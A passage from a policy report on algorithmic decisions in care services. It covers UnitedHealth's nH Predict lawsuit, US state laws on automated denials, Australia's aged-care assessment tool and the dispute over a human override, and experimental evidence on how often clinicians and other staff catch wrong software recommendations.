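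*Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims. Federal Medicare standards override almost all state law on Medicare Advantage plans, so the judge could not consider whether the denials were unfair under state insurance rules. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealthcare's documents had promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. That promise reserves care decisions for people by contract, and the court can examine whether the company kept it without deciding how much care anyone needed.

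None of the patients had finished the appeals process. Normally, that would have ended the case, but the judge excused them because finishing was almost impossible if their allegations were true. They alleged that the company answered each successful appeal with a new denial and paid the few claims that got near the last stage. The court has not yet decided whether these allegations are true. According to the ruling, UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict, but in its 2026 filing the company describes coordinators using it for planning and review dates.

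In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company paid and disciplined the staff who used it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the data, the rules or the source code. The case may therefore show how staff treated the estimates but not how accurate they were.

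The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue as a class, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). By August 2026, five of the eight named plaintiffs had died and were represented by their estates, according to the heading of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026). Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar class action in Kentucky.

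### Rules against denial by algorithm

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to decide whether care is necessary based on each patient's circumstances, and have barred them from relying on software that ignores those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, told Ross and Herman that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end care on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

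This rule is sensible, but it may not have changed much at naviHealth, where a physician already had to make every denial. It does not prohibit performance targets tied to the estimate, and an inspector would find it hard to tell from a file whether the doctor had reached an independent view. The inspector general's figures come from five months after the rule took effect, though they concern admissions. The Senate staff wanted CMS to go further and protect reviewers from undue influence by predictive software.

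Several states have passed laws of their own. Examples of those now in force are:

- **California:** Since January 2025, the Physicians Make Decisions Act has required a physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.
- **Texas:** Since September 2025, Senate Bill 815 has barred the firms and staff who review claims from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part.
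- **Arizona:** Since July 2026, House Bill 2175 has required a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity personally.

All three leave insurers free to automate approval, where a mistake usually costs the insurer and not the patient. But automating approvals can also affect denials. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and left the rest to staff. Reviews became faster and denials rose. The company said reviewers were finding evidence they had previously missed. That may be right, but a law that only requires a person to make each denial would allow the same model even if the company's explanation were wrong.

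The state laws would probably not have helped Lokken or Millam either, because the clause that defeated most of the Minnesota claims overrides state law on Medicare Advantage plans, apart from laws on licensing and solvency. People with other kinds of private insurance have more to gain from these laws. All three regulate insurers and the people who review claims for them, so none covers discharge by a nursing home. A home that used software to choose which residents to discharge would have to meet the federal conditions on grounds, notice and appeal, but these state laws would not stop it from using the software.

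### Predicting discharge from hospital

Hospitals have a good reason to want predictions of their own. A patient who is well enough to leave but has nowhere to go loses strength, risks infection and occupies a bed that someone else needs. Insurers can cause some of this delay. Ross and Herman describe a stroke patient who waited ten days in a North Carolina hospital while his plan refused to pay for a rehabilitation hospital.

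NaviHealth was working with 75 hospitals and clinics by 2015. Its coordinators run nH Predict while patients are still in hospital, and an early estimate gives the family time to put in a ramp or find a carer. Patrick Conway ran the UnitedHealth business unit that included naviHealth. In a 2022 paper, he and his colleagues reported that naviHealth had saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care. This figure measures insurers' savings, which could come from shorter delays, less unnecessary care or less necessary care.

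There is some evidence that prediction can shorten hospital stays. Hartford HealthCare, a group of seven hospitals in Connecticut, gave its staff daily predictions of which patients would be ready to leave within 24 or 48 hours. The team that built the system reported that the average stay fell by 0.67 days after staff adopted it. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the hospitals may explain part of the fall. In London, Chelsea and Westminster NHS trust began piloting a tool in 2025 that drafts discharge paperwork from patients' records. It does not need to predict when anyone will recover, because it is meant to reduce paperwork delays for patients whom doctors have already cleared to leave.

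## What happened when assessors could not overrule the algorithm?

UnitedHealth's defence is that its doctors could always reject an estimate from nH Predict. But Arkansas, and later Australia, let an algorithm set how much help a person could have at home, and did not allow the nurse or assessor who had met that person to change the result. These algorithms did not decide on restraint, complaints or discharge.

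Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited people on a Medicaid home care programme and used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help each person needed. After that, nurses asked a fixed list of questions, and software used the answers to sort each person into a group with a set number of hours. Many people lost hours although their health had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

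Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for several of these people and won, mainly on procedure. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices did not explain the cuts properly. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the algorithm in 2017, and a trial judge struck down the rule behind it in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The litigation also exposed mistakes in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes that nurses had been unable to correct. The courts did not hold that a nurse must be able to overrule an algorithm, so the state could have tried again after consulting the public and writing clearer letters.

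### How an interview becomes a budget

Australia's case is much larger. About 1.1 million older Australians get care through the country's home support system, and since 1 November 2025 the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set the result for those who ask for ongoing help at home. The fullest account of its method is in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal emails and briefings released under freedom of information law. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, described the same process in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026). It works like this:

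1. A trained assessor interviews the person, usually at home, and enters the answers. Where it seems necessary, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 validated scales, which are standard tests of things such as memory, mobility and depression.
2. An algorithm applies fixed rules in three layers. The first identifies what the person can do, and the second how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a person's case more complex than others with similar scores.
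3. The person is then ineligible, or qualifies for the entry-level Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or receives one of eight funding levels in the newer Support at Home programme.
4. For Support at Home, a separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.
5. An assessment delegate, who has not met the person, checks the entries against the assessor's notes and signs the decision.

The delegate's signature makes the last step look like a human decision, but the delegate can only have a wrong entry corrected and cannot choose another level. The formula is fixed and does not learn from new cases, so a ban on decisions by "AI" might not cover it.

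Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* gives the annual budgets as A$10,731 at level 1 and A$78,106 at level 8. An error of one level changes a person's budget by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. Someone who needs level 2 but gets level 1 receives about a third less than they should. Priority ratings also affect how long people wait. Rae said in March that people rated urgent receive their package within a month and that those rated high priority would now receive theirs within two.

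The same article explains why nobody can say how good the formula is. Ideally, researchers would assess many people, record what care they received, and check whether that care worked for people with different needs. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used the answers in an assessment to estimate how much support a person would need. Each of the 11 scales also has an error rate, and the errors build up when the scales are combined.

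### A trial that left room for a person to decide

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It then hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data, and the review is among the released documents. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside funding assessments without setting the funding itself. The reviewers thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before using it to set funding. They considered it important that a person might still make the final funding decision, and said it was outside their brief to judge whether the system could work without that person.

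Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial completed the scales for incontinence or depression (at most 660 people for each scale), probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors hardly used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

Taylor Fry understood that "substantial testing" would take place before the system went live, and that the results would inform how far a person kept final responsibility. The department settled that question in the second half of October 2025 and gave a legal reason. Officials concluded that the criteria for each funding level in the Aged Care Rules 2025 left nobody with the authority to approve a different level. But the government had written the Rules and could have included an override. The department withheld the legal advice.

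The department appears to have rushed the change. On 14 October, officials were still settling dot points on the override. On Sunday 19 October, one of them wrote that a set of draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department planned to issue the new assessment manual and phone the assessment organisations on 31 October, the day before the new system began. The phone script described the change as a clarification. An assessor who recommended ongoing home support had to accept the algorithm's result, and could not move someone from level 3 to level 4.

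The override function stayed in the software, but assessors were allowed to use it only to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to follow up with organisations whose staff used it for anything else, taking a "supportive and educational approach".

Officials also prepared answers to awkward questions. One question began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and the suggested answer was that assessors use their judgement when they fill in the tool. Another was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate scales.

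Only weeks earlier, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) had explained why government agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department removed the override without consulting care providers or consumer advocates.

### Requests for review

A person who disagrees with their level can ask the department to reconsider within 28 days of receiving the decision, and the department has up to 90 days to answer. Liao reports 989 requests since November 2025, against 170 in all of 2024–25. If most of the 989 had arrived by early June, requests were coming in at about 1,700 a year, ten times the earlier rate. Publicity about the tool and the novelty of the programme may explain some of the rise. The department had finalised 606 requests by early June.

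| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department confirmed the decision | 92 |
| Department changed the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not reported | 65 |

Of the 224 decisions that the department either confirmed or changed, it changed 132 (59%). As with the reversals of Medicare denials, this share is not an error rate, and it may not measure the algorithm's mistakes at all. Reviewers work under the same Rules as assessors, so a request probably succeeds only when the assessor's entries were wrong or incomplete. If the entries were accurate but the formula underrated the person's needs, the request would probably fail.

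Rae came close to accepting this in July, in *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026). He said the existing review was the right route for problems with the clinical assessment, but that other requests came from people whose needs the tool "doesn't neatly capture".

Most evidence of that second kind of error comes from people who see individual cases. The provider association Ageing Australia gave the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine warned ministers in April that the system was failing to identify key risks, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. These accounts show that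 errors happen but not how often, because nobody collects examples of people who were correctly assessed at level 4.

People also blame the algorithm for cuts in care it may not have caused. In March, a woman named Gaynor told ABC Melbourne that her husband, who has motor neurone disease, had gone from 14 hours of care a week to nine and a half, so on some days nobody could help her get him out of bed. Rae replied that a person's budget cannot fall after a new assessment. The presenter suggested that the budget had stayed the same while prices rose. If so, overriding the algorithm at his assessment would not have restored the lost hours.

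### The government's case for no override

Rae's main argument is that people with the same needs should get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. He said in June that "the rules have to be the same for everyone" (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). An assessor gathers the facts about the person, and software then applies the law to those facts.

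This is a serious argument, and the evidence Huq collected supports it. In sentencing and probation, discretion increased variation and sometimes made predictions worse. The argument is stronger when money is short. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An assessor who rounds up a person's needs because the family is persuasive makes someone else, who has no chance to object, wait longer.

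But the algorithm can be only as consistent as the answers it receives. One assessor may ask a proud man whether he can shower and write down "yes", while another asks to see the bathroom and finds a dry towel. The formula would score the same man differently, and if the difference moved him across a threshold, it could cost him thousands of dollars a year. Applying the same rules to everyone can also repeat the same error. In June, the government created a temporary priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were.

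The second argument concerns waste. Rae said that about A$4 billion was unspent in people's accounts when the old system ended, "from over-allocation for some people", and could have paid for care for others. AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* goes further, calling the money "wrongly allocated". Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* puts the balance at A$4.2 billion, or about A$14,000 a person.

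An unspent balance is weak evidence that assessors gave people too much. Someone may have money left over because they cannot find a provider with free staff, or because they are saving for the month their spouse goes into hospital. Rae himself blamed providers' limited capacity when critics pointed out in November that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The old programme also had only four funding levels, so even a perfect assessor would often have had to choose between too much and too little. Some of the A$4 billion may be overallocation, but neither Rae nor his critics have shown how much.

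The third argument is speed. Rae says people waited up to ten months for an assessment under the old system, while the median wait is now less than a month. This compares the old system's longest waits with the new system's typical wait. Waiting times also have little to do with the override, since an assessor could type a reason for choosing a different level in minutes.

Rae's last argument is that few people complain. In March he counted 800 review requests out of 180,000 assessments, less than half a percent. But families often do not know the reasoning behind the level, so many may not realise that they have grounds to ask. The department has also blamed wrong results on what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Entry errors probably do explain many of the 132 decisions it changed. For the rest, the claim is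 hard to test because assessors had no way to record that the entries were right and the level was wrong.

Greg Pugh, a department official, told senators that assessors' most common complaint was less about the results than about losing the ability to change them. Assessors who thought the results were nearly always right would have little reason to miss the override, so this is weaker reassurance than Pugh seemed to intend.

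### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. The Human Rights Commissioner and the Age Discrimination Commissioner welcomed it and called for human oversight and accessible review, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Anderson published his report on 26 October and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

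EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even those they judged clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not find out how an assessor's entries led to a result, which made the IAT a "technological black box". According to the article, the department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One would have let people read the rules behind an automated decision, get a plain explanation of it and ask for a review. The other would have created a watchdog to monitor such decisions.

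In an October 2025 email, a department official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The same official noted that the Rules set out only the first two layers and left out the equations for the third. The department published information on the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after its results became binding and three weeks before Anderson's report. Anderson welcomed the publication but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

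The department had not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. That undermines the argument that the algorithm makes decisions consistent, which depends on assessors entering good information. The department had also made too little use of complaints to find faults, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). One complaint came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, and whose expected wait under the system was ten to eleven months.

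Anderson's harshest criticism was that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The emails from the fortnight before the start date are consistent with that criticism.

He made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also wanted an independent clinical evaluation, a full review of the legislation and rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits. The department only "noted" the override recommendation and cited its own narrower plan for complex cases.

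The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received a wrong one. The department defended the tool by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The tool may therefore be more or less accurate than its critics believe. Anderson's case for an override rests on the harm of leaving a known wrong result in place, however common such results are.

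### The Senate's override and the government's exception

On 2 July 2026, before the Ombudsman reported, the Senate passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which the Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored together. Only the governing Labor Party voted against it, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). The Australian Greens called the vote a humiliation for the government in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill had not become law by late October, when Anderson found that assessors still had no authority to change a result.

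On the morning of the vote, Rae promised instead that delegates would be able to refer unusual cases to the head of his department, acting as System Governor. The government expects this route to open in January 2027. The two proposals differ in who holds the power and how often they could use it. The table describes the government's route as Rae explained it in July, when he was still consulting on the details.

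| | Senate bill | Government's route |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the result | A qualified assessor | The head of the department |
| When | Whenever the assessor judges that the tool has underrated someone's needs or urgency | When a delegate refers an exceptional case |
| What the person learns | The decision notice must explain how the tool was used | Not settled in July |
| Decisions since November 2025 | A right to reassessment | No special right, but people can ask for a new assessment |

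The bill would let assessors raise a result but not lower it. This protects the person being assessed, but every override would cost money or lengthen the queue, with no downward overrides to offset it. The government's fear that levels would gradually rise is reasonable. An obvious way to control this would be to record the reasons for overrides and audit a sample of them.

Rae expected "a very small number" of referrals through the government's route, although his interviewer pointed out that he had not yet settled what would trigger one. He also accepted that the route would take longer for the people who used it, who are likely to be among the sickest. Anderson doubted that it would be enough.

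A Senate committee agreed with the Ombudsman. Its interim report in November made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment. The report adds political weight but little new evidence about accuracy, and the committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne, belongs to one of the parties that sponsored the bill. The government has commissioned an independent review of both the funding and the priority algorithms, which may provide better evidence. It is due in the first half of 2027.

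### How much carries over from funding

Overrides correct individual mistakes and show where an algorithm tends to fail. Assessors were already asked for a reason each time they overrode the IAT. If they had been free to override it, the department would have had a growing list of cases in which someone who had met the person disagreed with the formula. An assessor could have recorded the first underrated case of motor neurone disease in the first week of November. Instead, the government acted seven months later, after complaints from families and charities. After November, the department monitored overrides to find assessors who were breaking the guidance. The same would apply to restraint software. If nurses cannot override a locked door, there will be no override records showing when it should have been open.

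The case also shows that a process can involve several people without any of them being able to change the result. Rae repeatedly pointed out that one person does the assessment, a second signs it off and a third handles any review. None of the three could give someone a level that the formula had not produced. Families were left with nobody who would answer for the result, since the assessors blamed the algorithm, the department blamed the assessors' entries, and the minister pointed to the rules. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* uses the term "agency laundering" for blaming an algorithm to distance oneself from a decision.

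Nobody has shown that assessors with an override would have set funding levels more accurately than the algorithm. Some of their overrides would have been wrong. Rae said in July that officials had looked at historical data on how assessors worked. That data might help answer the question if the department published it.

The consistency defence is also much weaker outside funding. Home care budgets come from a shared pot, so extra money for one person may mean less for another. If a nurse decides not to lock Mr Brown's corridor, no other resident is restrained for longer as a result. Other residents' safety matters, but protecting them depends on what he is likely to do tonight and what else might calm him, not on treating him the same as a man in another city. So even someone who accepts the government's argument for binding rules on funding has little reason to accept them for restraint.

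Deciding whether to uphold a complaint has even less in common with the IAT, because people usually disagree about what happened, and the IAT treats the facts an assessor enters as true. Sorting complaints by urgency is closer to what the priority algorithm does. That algorithm's failure with motor neurone disease suggests that software could put a whole type of complaint in the wrong queue if its designers had not considered that type.

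Discharge is the decision most directly connected to funding. If the formula gives a woman level 3 when she needs level 5, she may no longer be able to live at home. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits, co-payments and higher prices among the features of the programme that too often speed up older people's decline. A woman who moved into a care home for this reason would never receive a notice to leave, and she could formally challenge only her funding level.

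## When does an advisory tool become the decision-maker?

The IAT is a determinative tool because the law gave assessors no power to change its result. Most software in care services is harder to classify. A nurse may be free to reject a score but never do so, and a manager may sign every letter the software drafts. Whether such a tool is still advisory depends on what it does and on the position of the person using it.

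### From keeping records to locking doors

The table lists eight functions software can serve in these decisions. Each usually leaves a little less to a person than the one above it. Most of the examples in the last three rows are hypothetical.

| What the software does | Restraint | Complaints | Discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Logs when a bedroom door opens | Transcribes a phone call | Stores therapy notes |
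| Summarises | Condenses a month of behaviour notes | Condenses a long letter | Condenses a patient's file before a review |
| Flags | Alerts staff that a resident has left bed | Marks a letter that mentions an injury | Lists patients who may be ready to leave hospital |
| Scores | Estimates the chance that a resident will hit someone tonight | Rates severity out of ten | Predicts the length of a stay |
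| Recommends | Suggests a sedative | Suggests rejecting the complaint | Suggests ending payment on Friday |
| Sets a default | Fills in "lock the courtyard" on a draft behaviour support plan | Opens the form with "no further action" already selected | Enters a leaving date that staff must justify changing |
| Acts unless stopped | Locks a door in two minutes unless a nurse cancels | Closes a file in 14 days unless an officer objects | Sends a notice to leave at 5 pm unless the manager cancels |
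| Acts | Locks the door | Rejects the complaint and sends the letter | Ends the placement or stops payment |

The biggest step is from recommending to setting a default. When software recommends a sedative, nothing happens until a person decides to give one. When it sets a default, accepting its answer takes less effort than changing it. When it acts unless stopped, its answer takes effect even if nobody reads it. A night nurse who has two minutes to cancel a lock while she helps someone in another room to the toilet has no real chance to decide.

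The order is only a rough guide, because a tool with a modest function can also decide the outcome. A summary that leaves out bruises can end a complaint, and nH Predict only estimated the length of a stay until managers made the estimate a target. So what the person using the tool is able to do also matters.

### Five questions about the person who can say no

1. Can the person see the reasons for the output? A nurse who sees only "high risk" cannot tell whether Mr Brown's score rose because he hit someone last week or because one carer writes longer notes than the others.
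2. Do they have evidence that the tool lacks? A nurse who walks to his room may find another resident sitting in his chair. A manager who has only the notes that the software used can do little more than reread them.
3. Do they have the time and authority to disagree? The delegates who signed IAT results had no authority to choose another funding level.
4. What does disagreeing cost them? Accepting may take one click, while rejecting takes a written explanation and a call to a supervisor.
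5. How often do they disagree, and in which cases?

If the person has no authority to disagree, the tool makes the decision, whatever the provider calls it. If the answers to the other questions are poor, the tool probably decides in practice. The question about how often people disagree needs the most care, because staff who never reject an output may be inattentive or may have an excellent tool. To tell which, a provider needs to know how many of the wrong outputs staff reject, but it rarely knows which outputs were wrong, unlike researchers who plant the errors themselves.

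### How many wrong answers do clinicians catch?

In the experiment closest to care work, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through an online panel for *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. Participants rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, although on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones. The software was wrong more than half the time, which is much worse than any provider should tolerate, and the researchers did not verify participants' credentials.

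Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group given advice without inserted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

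Experience gives people some protection against a tool's wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to about 46%.

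A common proposal is to make clinicians decide before they see the software's answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI they had been told was 96% accurate. The researchers steadily lowered the AI's accuracy over four blocks, from 90% to 0%. Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% of participants reported noticing the decline without a prompt, and 37.5% did when asked directly.

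Deciding first did not help. In the last block, participants who had decided first scored 52%, and those who had seen the AI's answer first scored 65%. Those who decided first still judged about as well unaided as before, but they often gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the software, so the researchers suspect that the AI's advertised accuracy made participants doubt themselves more than the AI. The recordings were the only real evidence participants had, whereas a doctor in a clinic could also have examined the patient.

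Results are better where the software is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's advice in only 0.6% of 5,264 readings. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings. In 12 of the 120, or one in ten, a pathologist adopted the error and did harm by the researchers' strictest definition, which is still a far smaller share of errors than the nurses accepted.

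Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), was less encouraging. In 560 assessments, experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times and corrected a mistake because of good advice 29 times. Time pressure did not make them give way more often, but their errors seemed to be larger when they were in a hurry, as a nurse with forty residents usually is.

Clinicians also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners looking for disease in the gullet disregarded correct suggestions, and reached a wrong diagnosis, in 16% of cases. This supports the best argument against human review. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 95% are correct. Reviewers who behaved like Choudhury's participants would catch 25 of the 50 errors but reject about 156 of the 950 correct recommendations, raising the number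 of wrong outcomes from 50 to about 181. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the software is right less than about 75% of the time.

The real damage should be smaller, because reviewers would probably reject fewer recommendations from a tool that they knew was usually right. The calculation also counts every error equally. If a nurse wrongly rejects a recommendation to lock Mr Brown's door, he stays free, but staff have to watch him more closely and his neighbour may be at some risk. If she wrongly accepts one, he loses his freedom for the night. A home might reasonably accept several wrong rejections to avoid one wrong acceptance, but it should make that choice knowingly.

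### Overseers who often ignored the advice

Oversight also fails in ways other than automation bias. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether people stop an AI from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

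Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, and they followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this tendency to ignore a tool's advice "algorithm aversion". Most participants would have earned more money by following the advice.

Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. With advice from the fair model they favoured neither sex, and with discriminatory advice from the generic model they favoured men. A regulator who saw only that these overseers often disagreed with the software might have concluded that the oversight was working.

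The participants in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) chose under artificial conditions and for a few euros, so they had less reason to be careful than they would at work. The study's interviews may be more useful to care providers. The 13 professionals interviewed put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. In a care service, a manager with two staff off sick has an employer's interest in keeping residents quiet. The study recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

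### Child protection staff who caught faulty scores

People have done better in American child protection, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, much as a care service sorts complaints. The early evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which began giving its hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 in August 2016. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the families at highest risk, so investigation was the default.

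The county later discovered a glitch that had distorted some scores. This let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of the reports the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those the glitch had scored too low and about 30% of the others.

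Staff did this without any explanation of the scores. They could listen to the allegation and look up the family's records, and they had learned to do both before the tool arrived. This was a mild test because the glitch often changed a score only slightly. Software in 2016 also did not write fluent reasons for its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

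A randomised trial in a large Colorado county, run between November 2020 and March 2022, has since produced stronger evidence (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree unanimously on whether to investigate. For households chosen at random, the team could also look up a score that predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. Using the score was voluntary, and teams used it in at least 73% of decisions.

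The trial included 4,681 children. Those whose teams saw a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those whose teams did not. The teams with scores did not investigate more families in total, so they seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate. They did not simply follow the highest scores. The model summarised a family's history but had no information about the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led workers to think harder about what had changed in the family.

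Grimon and Mills also estimated, using a simulation, that teams with the score would do better than the score alone. They simulated this because the law did not allow a trial without people. Their main measure of harm, which combined several kinds of hospital visit, fell modestly, and the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Even so, the study is better evidence than the clinical experiments in one respect, because the staff were doing their real jobs and the researchers measured what happened to the children.

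### What makes an override work

The participants listening to heart sounds had little information besides the recording that the AI had also classified. The child protection teams had evidence the model lacked, time to consider it, colleagues to argue with, and no penalty for disagreeing. Nobody has tested these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Separate evidence probably does, because without it a reviewer can only guess whether the software is wrong.

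In care services, staff usually have to leave the screen to get that evidence. A nurse deciding on restraint has to see the resident, a clinician deciding on discharge has to examine the patient, and whoever rejects a complaint has to read the original letter and speak to the family. A remote reviewer who approves forty restraint requests an hour would be no better placed than the participants with headphones.

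Warnings about a particular case also seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained physicians diagnosed six fictional patients with access to ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which were seriously wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested both additions together, so either could explain the gain.

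Designers could instead hide any prediction that the software is unsure about, so that the person decides unaided. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares this with showing the prediction beside a yellow warning flag. Models are often least certain about groups with little past data, so hiding predictions would mean that staff decide unaided more often for people in those groups. The paper argues that a flag is easier to defend under UK equality law, but that it is uncertain whether flags lead to better decisions. A flag beside Mr Brown's score would show the nurse that the model is unsure, but she would still have no way to check that evening whether he was going to hit someone.

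Staff also need to keep the skills to disagree with the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers hired after the tool arrived would catch its mistakes as well as those hired before. People may also pick up the software's errors. In an experiment on classifying tissue samples, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings made people less likely to keep repeating a biased AI's mistakes after its advice stopped.

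### Oversight as an excuse for a bad tool

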